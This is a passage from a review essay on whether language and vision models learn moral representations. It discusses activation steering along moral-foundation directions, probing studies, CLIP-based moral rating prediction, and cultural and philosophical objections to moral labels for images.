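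Yu and colleagues also tried to break each direction into smaller parts using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a very large set. For each foundation, they picked the ten features closest to its direction and collected the web passages that activated those features most. GPT-5.1 described what the passages had in common, and human reviewers corrected about 8% of its descriptions.

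Some features fit their foundations, such as one in Llama for graphic accounts of extreme suffering. Others look like ordinary topics. A Llama feature listed under authority responds to assistants and their job titles, and a Qwen feature listed under care responds to descriptions of low-calorie food. The paper also cites one feature as a sign that Llama represents emotional distress separately from physical suffering, but its table lists that feature under authority and describes it as about organisational management. The claim that the foundations divide into neat moral components is therefore less secure than the claim that the directions exist.

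### Steering the answers to a questionnaire

To find out whether the models use these directions, Yu and colleagues steered the models along them during a standard moral foundations questionnaire, which asks respondents to rate statements from 1 to 5. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose and fell almost linearly with the strength of the steering. At the strengths used in this test, steering lowered general knowledge exam scores by at most 2.25 percentage points in the eleven models they checked.

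The effects are regular but often small. The strongest push was a fifth of the activation's usual size. The slopes that Yu and colleagues give for Llama-3.1-8B imply that such a push would raise a score by about 0.08 points in the base version and 0.28 points in the instruction-trained version. The instruction-trained version also responded nearly six times as strongly to the care direction as to the authority direction. Yu and colleagues chose the layer with the strongest response among those where the response was nearly linear. The figure of 68 out of 70 therefore means that almost every model has at least one layer where steering works.

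If the directions represent values, pushing a model from authority towards care should also change its answers to questions outside Moral Foundations Theory. On a separate questionnaire about values such as benevolence and tradition, 76% of the changes went the way psychologists would predict. The models were also predicted to describe their own politics as more liberal, but only four of the 14 did. Six moved the opposite way and four did not change.

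Questionnaires can also mislead when a language model answers them. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave six text-only models a Norwegian version of an earlier moral foundations questionnaire, which includes two items to catch inattentive respondents. Three models failed this check, although some of them had average scores close to those of real Norwegians. A fourth, Qwen3-8B, apparently responded more to the digits than to their meaning, since it had a 99% chance of passing when 1 was the low end of the scale but only 30% when 1 was the high end.

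When Andersen and Dichas steered the models, they flattened the whole moral profile and could not shift one moral foundation at a time. They built each direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and added it at a fixed middle layer, while Yu and colleagues averaged over hundreds of scenes and searched for the best layer. Andersen and Dichas's much simpler method probably explains the different outcomes, which suggests that steering a particular moral concern requires constructing the direction and choosing the layer carefully.

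Both studies measured models' statements about values. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure side effects such as changes in refusals, bias or toxicity, so their steering results don't show whether the same directions could make a model's conduct safer.

### What the foundation directions share

Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions for care, fairness and other moral values in three text-only base models from the OLMo family, with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. If a model had learned only to tell moral text from other text, these directions would all point the same way, and the cosine similarity between any two would be close to 1. If it had learned several unrelated concepts, the directions would be at right angles, with cosines near 0.

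Reblitz-Richardson used 40 pairs of sentences for each of six moral foundations, including liberty, matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, grammar and topic. For each foundation, he trained a probe on 32 pairs and tested it on the other eight. The probes were almost always right, but with only 16 test sentences per foundation, even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

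In the smallest model, the average cosine between two foundation directions was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. Reblitz-Richardson then built directions in the same way for six non-moral concepts: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013, or almost exactly a right angle. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the moral directions are distinct but share a component that is specific to morality compared with the other concepts.

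The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because tense and topic have little to do with each other, while care and fairness are both kinds of moral concern. A fairer test would compare the foundations with six varieties of another broad subject, such as sports, whose directions would probably share a component too. The shared component could also represent emotion, since moral sentences tend to be emotional. Reblitz-Richardson named a control that would check for this but did not run it. Still, the result suggests that the model has a general representation of moral text alongside more specific ones.

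The most persuasive evidence that this structure emerges from ordinary training comes from 37 copies of the smallest model, saved at different points early in its training. Before training, the probes were right 51% of the time, no better than chance, and the average cosine was 0.06. Accuracy rose to 73% after 1,000 steps and 97% after 5,000. By then the cosine had reached 0.34, and it later declined slowly to 0.29. The probes used the same labelled sentences at every stage, so their improvement must have come from what the model had learned, and its training included no moral labels.

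Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that the foundations fall into two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold communities together. The answers of the 1,282 Norwegians whom Andersen and Dichas compared with their models clearly show this pattern. Correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.67 between foundations in the same group, and from 0.08 to 0.37 between foundations in different groups.

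Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the grouping in the models, but the test could not have produced a significant result. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even if the theory's division fitted the directions best, the p-value would be 0.1, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The division's rank is more informative. In the smallest model, it was never higher than fourth at any layer, which is weak evidence against the theory's grouping in that model.

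The foundations may also explain only part of how a model represents a moral situation. Reblitz-Richardson trained further probes on dilemmas, such as one about a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because the official procedure would prolong the pain by hours. The directions for the two conflicting foundations accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for uninvolved foundations. Much of the rest may be due to the dilemmas reading like stories, unlike the other sentences.

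### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies find moral structure in models that have only learned to predict text, and neither finds the theory's grouping. Loyalty and authority are very close in all 14 of Yu and colleagues' models, and they are also the closest pair at the layer that Reblitz-Richardson shows in detail. In both studies, fairness tends to be nearer to authority than to care, although the theory would put it with care.

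The studies conflict most clearly over sanctity. Yu and colleagues found that it stood apart from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models. In the smallest OLMo model, it grouped with care at 10 of 16 layers. The studies also differ on how distinct the foundations are. Yu and colleagues describe them as highly separable, yet their measurements show loyalty and authority almost merging. In the OLMo model, the directions for those two are about 70 degrees apart.

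The studies differ in many ways, so the cause is hard to identify. Yu and colleagues used larger models from several developers, compared moral wrongs with breaches of convention, and measured how far apart the scores of Reddit posts were. Reblitz-Richardson used small models from one developer, compared moral sentences with neutral ones, and measured angles between directions. Reblitz-Richardson's small sample may also have played a part, because each probe had more than 2,000 weights but was trained on only 32 pairs of sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the training on random resamples of the pairs, the directions were fairly stable in the middle and later layers but less so in the early ones.

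The directions seem to depend heavily on which sentences are used to compute them. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions in the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 of the psychologists' validated scenes, part of the same set that Yu and colleagues had expanded. The cosines between the old and new directions ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. These are higher than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the two authority directions still have little in common. Using only five scenes per foundation must have added noise.

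The evidence that text models learn something about morality is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular map of it. Yu and colleagues interpret their map as supporting the theory that human morality has several distinct dimensions over the rival theory that all of morality is about harm. That seems premature, because sanctity's position on the map may depend on which models and sentences a researcher chooses.

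### Reading moral ratings from pictures

Research on images has mostly addressed the simpler question of whether moral ratings can be predicted from a model's representation of a picture. Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *Visual moral inference and communication*, tested this with an unmodified CLIP model and the rated photographs in SMID. They used ridge regression, which predicts a rating as a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in an embedding and discourages large weights. They fitted the weights on 80% of the photographs and predicted the ratings of the rest.

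The table gives the R² for the overall moral rating, which runs from blameworthy to praiseworthy, and the average R² across that rating and the relevance of each of the five foundations.

| What the prediction used | Moral rating | Average of six ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Words in a caption, counted | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| CLIP embedding of the caption | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| CLIP embedding of the picture in greyscale | 0.62 | 0.59 |
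| CLIP embedding of the picture in colour | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Colour picture and caption together | 0.68 | 0.63 |

A weighted sum of CLIP's existing features accounts for about two thirds of the variation in people's moral ratings of new photographs. The pictures predicted the ratings far better than their captions did, and adding the captions to the pictures hardly helped. However, the captions came from an automatic captioning service, and thoughtful human descriptions might have done better. Colour contributed slightly to the predictions.

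The weighted sum may rely partly on features that only correlate with morality. Zhu and colleagues report that their approach also predicts ratings of how pleasant and how arousing a picture is. Pleasant pictures are often morally good, and a classifier can easily confuse the two qualities, as Schramowski and colleagues' classifier did when it flagged spiders. CLIP's embeddings predict moral judgements well (R² = 0.67), but this result doesn't measure how much of that success comes from distinctly moral content.

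An older kind of network did much worse. In *MoralNet*, a preliminary conference abstract, Lauer, Drożdż and colleagues (2025) retrained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to sort SMID pictures into ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each foundation. It chose the right category for 27.4% of 589 new pictures. A simpler classifier, given only the original AlexNet's guesses about the objects in each picture, was right for 23.6%, or about 22 fewer pictures. Simple colour statistics helped very little. Lauer and colleagues suggest that the identity of the objects may be important for moral classification.

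The two results aren't directly comparable, because choosing one of ten categories is harder than predicting a rating. The difference in training may also matter. AlexNet learned to name objects, whereas CLIP learned from captions in which people said what was happening and sometimes what they thought of it. If CLIP's moral information comes from these captions, it learned morality from plenty of moral language, even though it had no moral labels.

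Lauer and colleagues also scanned the brains of 30 people while they judged 120 of the pictures. Activity in the visual cortex distinguished between the moral categories and correlated weakly with MoralNet's output, at 0.19 on average. This suggests that people's visual systems respond to cues like those the network uses, but it isn't evidence that networks learn moral content without labels, because MoralNet was trained with labels. Neither image study steered a model, so the two studies show that the representations contain moral information, but not that any model uses it.

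### Moral information that does not organise similarity

Condez and colleagues write that current image-text encoders "lack the ability to interpret or reason about the moral dimensions of content". If this means that the encoders contain little moral information, Zhu and colleagues' results contradict it. So does the success of Condez and colleagues' own classifier, the Visual Moral Compass, for which they retrained only CLIP's last layer. The retraining may have added some moral information, but much of it must have come from the earlier layers, which ordinary training had produced.

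Plain CLIP nevertheless did poorly when Condez and colleagues searched for pictures with the same moral labels. The results are compatible because they test different things. A simple example shows how. Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, the first for photographic style and the second for moral content, and consider three pictures:

- a monochrome handshake, (5, 1)
- a monochrome execution, (5, −1)
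- a colour handshake, (−5, 1)

The cosine similarity between the monochrome handshake and the execution is (25 − 1) / 26, or about 0.92. Between the two handshakes it is (−25 + 1) / 26, or about −0.92. A search that starts from the monochrome handshake would return the execution first. Yet a probe that uses only the second number would separate the handshakes from the execution perfectly. The moral information is present, but style dominates the similarity because it varies more.

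Reblitz-Richardson found the same pattern in text. The probes could identify the moral sentences for each foundation almost perfectly. But when an algorithm grouped the moral sentences by the similarity of their activations, without labels, the groups barely matched the foundations. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the best result was 0.03.

Condez and colleagues are therefore right that ordinary training doesn't arrange CLIP's embeddings by moral content, but a poor retrieval score doesn't prove that the embeddings lack moral information.

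The value of rearranging the embeddings, as MoralCLIP does, depends on how they are used. Programs that compare embeddings directly, such as image search engines and tools that remove near-duplicates from datasets, would behave differently with MoralCLIP. A content filter can learn its own weights from a modest number of labelled pictures and ignore the rest of the embedding. A vision-language model also learns how to use its encoder's output, so it may only need the moral information to be present. The case for rearranging the embeddings is therefore weaker for content filters and vision-language models than the retrieval scores suggest.

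## The objection that moral labels are culturally contingent

Moral labels come from people, whether developers use them to rearrange a model's embeddings or only to train a small classifier on top. Someone rates a photograph, and training then treats the rating as a property of the photograph, like its colour. The cultural objection is that the model then presents the judgement of particular raters to all its users as a fact about the image.

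*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in India in which Brahmins thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Suppose a photograph shows a man in a barber's chair, and the caption mentions that his father died on Tuesday. Raters in Ohio would probably call the scene neutral, while those Brahmins would call it wrong. If a research team asks only the Ohioans, the model learns to label the scene neutral, and a user in Varanasi gets that label with no sign of where it came from.

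The objection doesn't depend on moral relativism, since someone who believes in a single true morality can still doubt that the average opinion of a few dozen raters reveals it. The objection also doesn't apply to all labels. The label "dog" comes from raters too, but almost any group of raters would have given it.

### How ratings became labels

MoralCLIP's human labels come from SMID, an image database that Crone, Bode and colleagues built for psychologists, who had relied mostly on written scenarios (*The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, 2018). The researchers paid 476 online workers, about 90% in the United States and the rest in India, to search Flickr and Wikimedia for pictures of concepts such as theft, teamwork and cruelty. They added some pictures of their own and removed those with restrictive licences, famous people or prominent text, which left 2,941.

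A different set of 2,716 people then rated the pictures. Of these, 1,812 were workers in the United States on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 904 were psychology undergraduates at the University of Melbourne. Each person rated 30 to 40 pictures on eight five-point scales. One scale ran from immoral to moral, and five others measured how much the picture made the rater think about each moral foundation. Together, the raters gave 820,525 ratings, or about 35 for each picture on each scale.

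Crone and colleagues made sure that, on every scale, each picture had ratings from at least five American liberals, five conservatives, five people with other politics and five Australian students. But they did not balance religion or other characteristics across pictures, and they acknowledge that such differences would affect the ratings. They also warn that the photographs may reflect a "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) perspective. The raters were online workers and students from two rich, mainly English-speaking countries, although Condez and colleagues call SMID an expert-annotated dataset and describe its thousands of annotators as demographically diverse.

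These raters often disagreed. Crone and colleagues measured the share of the variation in individual ratings that came from the picture rather than from the rater or from chance. It was between 0.40 and 0.60 for the moral rating and below 0.40 for every foundation, with care the highest and fairness the lowest. Yet the averages were very reliable, with scores of at least 0.75 on all eight scales. These results are compatible because averaging cancels individual differences. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

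k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With r = 0.3 and k = 35, this is 10.5 / 11.2, or about 0.94, so another 35 people from the same pool would probably produce a similar average. This figure can't be used to predict the average from a different pool.

Condez and colleagues turned these averages into labels using moral-rating cut-offs of 3.5 for virtue and 2.5 for vice. They applied the label to every foundation with an average relevance above 2.84.

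An invented example shows how these cut-offs treat a divided audience. Suppose that a photograph shows a boy bowing to the ground before his grandfather, and everyone agrees that it has to do with authority. One group admires the boy's respect and gives the picture an average moral rating of 4.5. A second group finds the scene humiliating and gives it 1.5. If the first group supplies 80% of the raters, the pooled average is

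0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 3.9

and the picture gets the label for the virtue of authority. If each group supplies half, the average is 3.0 and the picture is neither virtuous nor vicious. If the first group supplies only 20%, the average is 2.1 and the picture gets the vice label. In general, the picture is virtuous when the first group makes up more than two thirds of the raters and vicious when it makes up less than one third. Nobody in either group has changed their mind.

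The even split gives the bowing boy a neutral rating for authority, but Condez and colleagues' label "neither" also requires low relevance, so the picture fits none of their categories for that foundation. Their scheme therefore tends to leave a picture unlabelled on a foundation that divides people. Their classifier, the Visual Moral Compass, still had to choose virtue, vice or neither for every new picture, however divisive.

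The example is extreme. An even split between 4.5 and 1.5 gives a standard deviation of at least 1.5, about the level of the most disputed pictures in SMID. Raters were almost unanimous on some other pictures. Ratings can also vary widely for reasons other than a difference in values. Crone and colleagues point out that a picture may be ambiguous, so that some people see play-fighting and others see an assault, or that a single person may have mixed feelings about it. Their ratings can't separate these causes from moral disagreement.

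### Whether the categories are the same everywhere

The foundations themselves might also be culturally specific. Psychologists have studied this with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how strongly people endorse each foundation. Of the people whose answers helped validate the questionnaire, 80% were from the United States and 87% were White, according to *Testing Measurement Invariance of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire Across 27 Countries* (Iurino and Saucier, 2018).

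To compare countries, a questionnaire must measure the same thing in each of them. Psychologists usually model a person's answer to a question as

answer = a + b × concern + noise

where "concern" is how much the person cares about, for example, purity. The number b is the question's loading, which says how strongly the answer depends on the concern, and a is the answer of someone with a concern of zero. If b differs between two countries, the same difference in concern produces different gaps between answers. If a differs, two people with the same concern answer differently. Researchers can compare average scores only if both numbers are about the same in the two countries. They must also check a more basic condition, that the questions fall into the same five groups.

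Iurino and Saucier tested a 20-question version with 8,055 people in 27 countries and found that the five-group model fitted the answers less well than the usual standards require. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, also found that the five groups did not fit the answers of 1,496 students to a Dutch translation. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, a study of 30 societies, does support the five groups, although the loadings differed between WEIRD societies and others. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether people everywhere sort moral concerns into these five groups, and neither of the two large studies supports comparing countries' average scores directly.

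The questions may have caused some of the trouble. Atari and colleagues, who include two of the theory's developers, wrote a new questionnaire and tested it in 25 populations, in local languages. They report that it is reliable and valid across cultures, but to achieve this they had to change the theory by splitting fairness into two foundations. Equality means that everyone gets the same treatment or share, and proportionality means that rewards match effort or merit. A photograph of a manager giving a large bonus to her best salesman could show the virtue of proportionality and a breach of equality. MoralCLIP has one fairness label for both. Combining the two may partly explain why SMID's raters agreed least about fairness, though nobody has tested that.

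Even with the better questionnaire, the foundations were connected differently in different populations, and the most influential ones varied. People within the same population also differed substantially. PsyPost (2024), a psychology news site, reports that conservatives scored higher on loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality, while liberals put more weight on care and equality. Women put more weight than men on equality and purity. These comparisons probably miss some of the variation, because all the respondents were educated enough to complete an online survey.

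Later results with the new questionnaire are respectable but uneven. *The immorality of too much money*, a study in 20 nations, measured how consistently people answered the questions about each foundation. A common standard for this measure is 0.70. The questions about care scored 0.86 in Argentina and 0.88 in Belgium, while those about purity scored 0.68 in both countries. In March 2026 there was still no validated German version, and *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) was only a plan for producing one.

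This research bears on picture labels indirectly, because the questionnaires measure people's principles, and two people with different principles might still agree that a photograph shows cruelty. But the results undermine the assumption that five categories from one research tradition neutrally describe what everybody sees.

### How much groups disagree about particular cases

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study of moral disagreement across countries. It used illustrated dilemmas to ask website visitors which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill, and collected nearly 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. When the researchers grouped 130 countries by their average preferences, they found a Western, an Eastern and a Southern cluster. The preference for sparing the young over the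 old was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the Southern one, and the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

Some preferences were widely shared, such as saving more lives and saving humans over animals. The sample was very large but not representative, since visitors chose to take part and many were young, educated men. The clusters also describe national averages, which can differ between two countries even when most of their citizens would make the same choices.

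*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) compared groups on a task much closer to labelling. Its dataset, DIVE, holds 1,000 AI-generated pictures, each with its prompt. The 637 raters belonged to 30 groups of roughly equal size, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. They rated on a five-point scale how harmful they found each picture and how harmful they thought others would find it. Agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.24, partly because the researchers had favoured pictures that divided earlier raters.

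The differences between groups were real but small. A randomly chosen rating by a woman was more severe than one by a man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black and White raters, the largest gap between ethnic groups, and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest generations. When people rated harm to others instead of harm to themselves, the probability fell to 0.52 for women and men and to 0.53 for Black and White raters.

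Small differences can still change a label when the average rating is close to the cut-off. Rastogi and colleagues simulated an ordinary safety review, in which five people rate each picture and the average decides whether it is safe. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. South Asian, Latino and Black raters would each probably have flagged 24 to 28 pictures for bias that the other raters would have passed, about 6% of the 450 pictures in the bias category.

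Professional standards did not remove the problem, because raters trained in safety policy passed many pictures that the more diverse raters considered biased. Two automatic safety classifiers also passed many of them. Rastogi and colleagues did not know the policy raters' backgrounds, so they could not tell whether the policy or the raters' backgrounds caused the difference.

DIVE supports a more modest objection than critics usually make. Ratings depend on who gives them, especially for pictures that might demean a group, but most disagreement was between individuals, and a rater's gender, age and ethnicity predicted little about any single rating. All the raters came from one recruitment website, and differences between countries could be larger. The raters also judged harm rather than moral foundations.

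### Models trained without labels

A model trained without moral labels isn't culturally neutral either, because ordinary training data also come from particular people, and much of the text on the internet is in English. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) tested how this affects text-only models. They put verbs into questions such as "Should I smile?" and found the direction along which a model's embeddings of good and bad actions differed most. Then they scored actions along this direction in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German.

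In a model trained on many languages, the scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the language. Its German and English scores correlated at 0.95, compared with 0.89 for separate German and English models. For Chinese and English, the figures were 0.94 and 0.91. Hämmerl and colleagues think English may have influenced German and Chinese, but the correlation with English did not rise for Arabic and fell slightly for Czech. They found that the models' moral biases differed between languages, and that these differences did not necessarily match those between the languages' speakers.

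The models are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about recent ones. The test also favoured similarity, because Hämmerl and colleagues machine-translated most of the questions from an English set. A norm about mourning and haircuts would be tested only if the English set included it. Still, the study weakens the cultural objection as an argument for training without labels. SMID's raters are at least known, and researchers can criticise their selection, whereas nobody can list the people whose opinions shaped a model through several hundred million captions.

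### Disagreement and moral truth

Defenders of labels can reply that disagreement doesn't show that every answer is equally good. People once disagreed widely about slavery, and those who defended it were wrong. Some disputes over pictures are also purely factual. If half the raters think two boys are fighting and half think they are playing, a few more seconds of video might settle the matter.

This reply is correct, but it does little to support the labels, because a count of ratings only records opinions. A developer who relies on the reply would have to defend the label "virtue" on the bowing boy by explaining why his deference is good, rather than presenting the label as a measurement. She would also have to accept that the majority of her raters may be wrong, which gives her a reason to overrule them.

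A more practical reply is to rely on the concerns that vary least, and care is the obvious candidate. SMID's raters agreed about care more than about any other foundation, as did the students who later checked MoralCLIP's labels. Condez and colleagues note that psychologists often regard care as a universal concern. The shared preference for saving more lives in the Moral Machine also supports this choice.

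A model limited to care would cover many of the pictures most important for content filtering, such as beatings and abuse. But it would lose most of what was supposed to distinguish MoralCLIP from cruder safety training, because it would have no label for a betrayal, a rigged election or a desecrated grave. The evidence that care is universal has gaps. Agreement between Americans and Australians doesn't show that other populations agree, and Atari and colleagues report that the original questionnaire measured care and fairness especially poorly in most of the less WEIRD populations. People may also share a concern for suffering but disagree about whose suffering counts, as the Southern cluster's weaker preference for humans over pets suggests.

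### Keeping the disagreement in the data

Researchers often treat disagreement between raters as an error to remove. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, did this with moral labels on tweets, news articles and Reddit comments. They measured disagreement over a text by its entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

where each p is a label's share of all the labels that annotators gave the text. If everyone chooses the same label, H = 0. If the choices divide evenly between two labels, H = 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and it rises further as more labels divide the choices.

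Removing the texts with the highest entropy improved a classifier's scores on tweets, made little difference on Reddit comments and did not help on news. A second method, which removed individual labels that didn't match those on similar texts, improved the scores on all three. But Mokhberian and colleagues removed the difficult cases before they set aside a test set, which also made the test easier. Some of what they removed was not error. One of their examples is a tweet celebrating the arrest of six police officers after a man died in custody. They say its labels depended on whether the annotator supported the police. A classifier trained without such tweets may score better, but people will still use it to classify them.

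The alternative is to train on the whole distribution of raters' opinions. If 60% of raters call a picture good, 10% neutral and 30% bad, the training target p is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) instead of the single label "virtue". A classifier that outputs three probabilities q can learn from this target with the loss −Σ p log q, which is lowest when q equals p. SMID already includes these proportions for the overall moral rating of every picture, so researchers could do this without new raters. For the five moral foundations, however, it gives only averages and measures of spread.

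A distribution shows a user that people disagree, but it still depends on who the raters were. In the bowing boy example, the model would learn an 80/20 split from one pool and a 50/50 split from the other. A distribution also doesn't show who disagrees with whom. A march for abortion rights and a march against abortion could both divide raters evenly, and a model trained on the totals would treat them as morally identical, although almost everyone who admires one dislikes the other. Finally, a content filter must either remove a picture or leave it up, and a distribution gives it no rule for choosing between them.

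Developers could preserve who disagrees with whom by conditioning the labels on a community, so that the model predicts how a particular group would judge a picture. This requires far more data. SMID guarantees only five ratings per picture from each American political group. If ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 1, the average of five has a standard error of about 0.45, while MoralCLIP's cut-offs for vice and virtue are only one point apart. DIVE covers groups much better, but its 31,980 usable ratings come to about one per group per picture. Its 637 raters were paid $22.50 each, or about $14,300 in total. At that rate, twenty ratings per group for the same 1,000 pictures would cost roughly $270,000, and MoralCLIP's training set was 15 times larger, at 15,000 pictures. Mokhberian and colleagues note the same difficulty with training a separate model for each annotator, since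 most annotators label too few items and the training is expensive.

A cheaper method is to have an existing model predict the group's answers. Rastogi and colleagues prompted a small vision-language model, with 4 billion parameters, to rate the DIVE pictures as a member of each group. Its ratings correlated with the group's real ratings at about 0.23, compared with 0.02 when the prompt didn't mention a group. Adding examples of real ratings didn't help. The correlation of 0.02 suggests that the model was barely doing the task without a group in the prompt, so the improvement may not reflect any knowledge of the groups. A stricter test would check whether the ratings the model gives as a member of one group match that group's real ratings better than they match other groups'. Larger models might do better, but they could also learn stereotypes, which would miss how much people in DIVE differ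 within a group.

Somebody must also decide which communities count and which one applies to a given user. A woman in Varanasi might not want a model to judge her photographs by the average view of her city. Condez and colleagues concede that averaging erases differences in moral judgement, but defend it because it gives stable labels for training. They add that keeping the variation would mean storing conflicting labels for the same picture and changing how researchers build datasets and train models. They describe the work involved fairly, but did not attempt it.

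### Fair procedure

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that people will continue to disagree about which moral theory is true, so developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. He discusses three ways to find them. Developers could look for values that different traditions already share, such as those behind human rights. They could ask what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Or they could combine people's actual views through voting or a similar method.

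For labels, this makes the choice of raters a question of representation. SMID and DIVE offer partial answers. Crone and colleagues guaranteed a minimum number of ratings from each American political camp, and Rastogi and colleagues gave 30 demographic groups about equal weight. Neither is the obviously fair choice. In the example of the bowing boy, suppose that the first group makes up 80% of the population. Counting every person equally gives an average of 3.9 and the label "virtue", while counting both groups equally gives 3.0 and no label. The first method lets a large group outvote a small one on every picture, including pictures of the small group's own customs. The second gives each member of the small group four times as much influence as a member of the large one, and it lets whoever defines the groups influence the labels.

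A fair procedure can also produce a bad result. If most people in a fairly chosen pool approve of mocking a disabled man, the procedure labels the mockery as harmless. Gabriel's other two methods offer some protection. They let a developer refuse labels that conflict with basic rights, or that nobody would accept if they didn't know whether they might be the man in the picture. But the developer is then relying on a substantive moral principle that people can also dispute. A platform could instead give the model its own written policy at run time, though someone would still have to write it.

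Consent is a further problem for existing labels. SMID's raters agreed to take part in a psychology study, and Crone and colleagues mention computer vision only as one of several possible uses. The raters said what they thought of photographs, and nobody asked them what an AI model should treat as virtuous for other people. Some might have answered differently if they had known their answers would set a standard.

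## The objection that moral labels are reductive

A moral label can leave out most of what matters even when the raters are chosen fairly and all agree. For example, every rater might label a photograph of a woman slipping a loaf of bread under her coat in a shop as cheating, the vice opposed to fairness. They would not know whether her children are hungry, whether she owns the shop, or whether the photograph is a still from a film. Raters who did know could not record it, because the label includes only a moral foundation and whether the image shows its virtue or its vice.

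People who call moral labels reductive may mean that moral significance depends too heavily on context, that the five foundations are the wrong categories, or that predicting verdicts isn't moral competence. Answering one of these complaints doesn't answer the others.

### Context inside and outside the frame

Reading a book is fine on a sofa but wrong while driving. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents NormLens, a dataset of such cases. Each item pairs a short description of an action with a photograph that supplies the context.

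To find cases, Han and colleagues gave ChatGPT 15,000 picture descriptions. For each, it invented actions that would be acceptable in that scene and other scenes in which the same actions would be wrong. After ChatGPT had filtered out the failures, they searched 1.4 million captions for photographs that matched the second kind of scene. Five people then judged each of about 2,200 pairs of a photograph and an action, calling the action wrong, okay or physically impossible. Other workers discarded judgements whose explanations made no sense.

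ChatGPT had considered all of these actions wrong in their scenes, but people often disagreed. They were unanimous on 934 pairs, calling the action wrong in only 187, okay in 350 and impossible in 397. They split between two answers on another 1,049 pairs and gave all three answers on 230. Han and colleagues attribute the splits to culture and perspective, but many were about whether the action was possible at all. On 552 pairs, a quarter of the total, one person called the action wrong and another called it okay.

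The models tested are now old, but one comparison is still useful. GPT-4 scored 43.2% on the unanimous pairs when given only the description of the action, and 74.7% when also given another model's caption of the photograph. Guessing would score 33.3%. The scene therefore held information that the description of the action lacked.

NormLens shows that an action can't have a fixed moral label, because whether it is acceptable depends on the setting. Reading a book is usually fine, but not while driving. NormLens is often the first example people give when they argue that a picture can't have a fixed label either, but a picture shows the setting. The problem applies to classifiers like the one Jeong and colleagues trained on written scenarios, which would give "I read a book" the same label wherever it happened. MoralCLIP's raters saw whole photographs, so they could take details such as a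 steering wheel into account.

A label for a whole photograph has a different weakness, because one scene can contain several actions. In the photograph of the driver, it is wrong for the driver to read, sensible to check the mirror, and fine for a passenger to read a novel. The obvious remedy is to rate an action in a scene. Han and colleagues did this, and the later dataset MM-SCALE does it with graded ratings. Models can learn from such ratings. After Han and colleagues trained the vision-language model LLaVA on machine-made examples from a set of 90,000, the share of wrong actions it recognised rose from 3.2% to 34.8%, while its score on acceptable actions fell from 98.6% to 92.3%.

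Rating actions doesn't help when the relevant context is outside the frame. The picture of the woman in the shop doesn't show whether she has already paid. A careful rater would say they can't tell, but NormLens didn't offer that answer, and MoralCLIP's labels don't include it. MoralCLIP's "neither" label means that a picture is morally neutral, not that the rater can't tell.

### Moral particularism

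The philosopher Jonathan Dancy makes a more radical claim about context, known as moral particularism. He argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another, or not count at all. Most people accept the weaker claim that one consideration can outweigh another. They might say that theft always counts against an act, but that a child's hunger can count for more.

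For example, the fact that people will enjoy an event is usually a reason to hold it. But if a crowd enjoys watching a man being whipped, their enjoyment makes the event worse. Dancy thinks reasons for belief work the same way. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

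If Dancy is right, a system that assigned "smiling crowd" a fixed positive value and added it to the values of everything else in a picture would be wrong in principle. Trained networks don't have to work like that. Let s be 1 if a crowd is smiling and 0 if not, and let v be 1 if somebody is being whipped and 0 if not. Suppose that a model scores pictures with

score = s − 2v − 3sv

Smiles raise the score from 0 to 1 at a wedding but lower it from −2 to −4 at a whipping. The term that combines smiles with the whipping reverses their effect, and a network with several layers can learn such terms from labelled examples. Even a linear probe may add up features that earlier layers have already combined.

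Particularism therefore counts against a fixed dictionary of good and bad features, but much less against labelling whole cases. A particularist might even prefer labelled cases to written principles, since she doubts that principles can capture what people know when they judge a case well. She would object that MoralCLIP's training treats two scenes with identical labels as a perfect moral match, even though care may matter in one scene for reasons that don't apply in the other.

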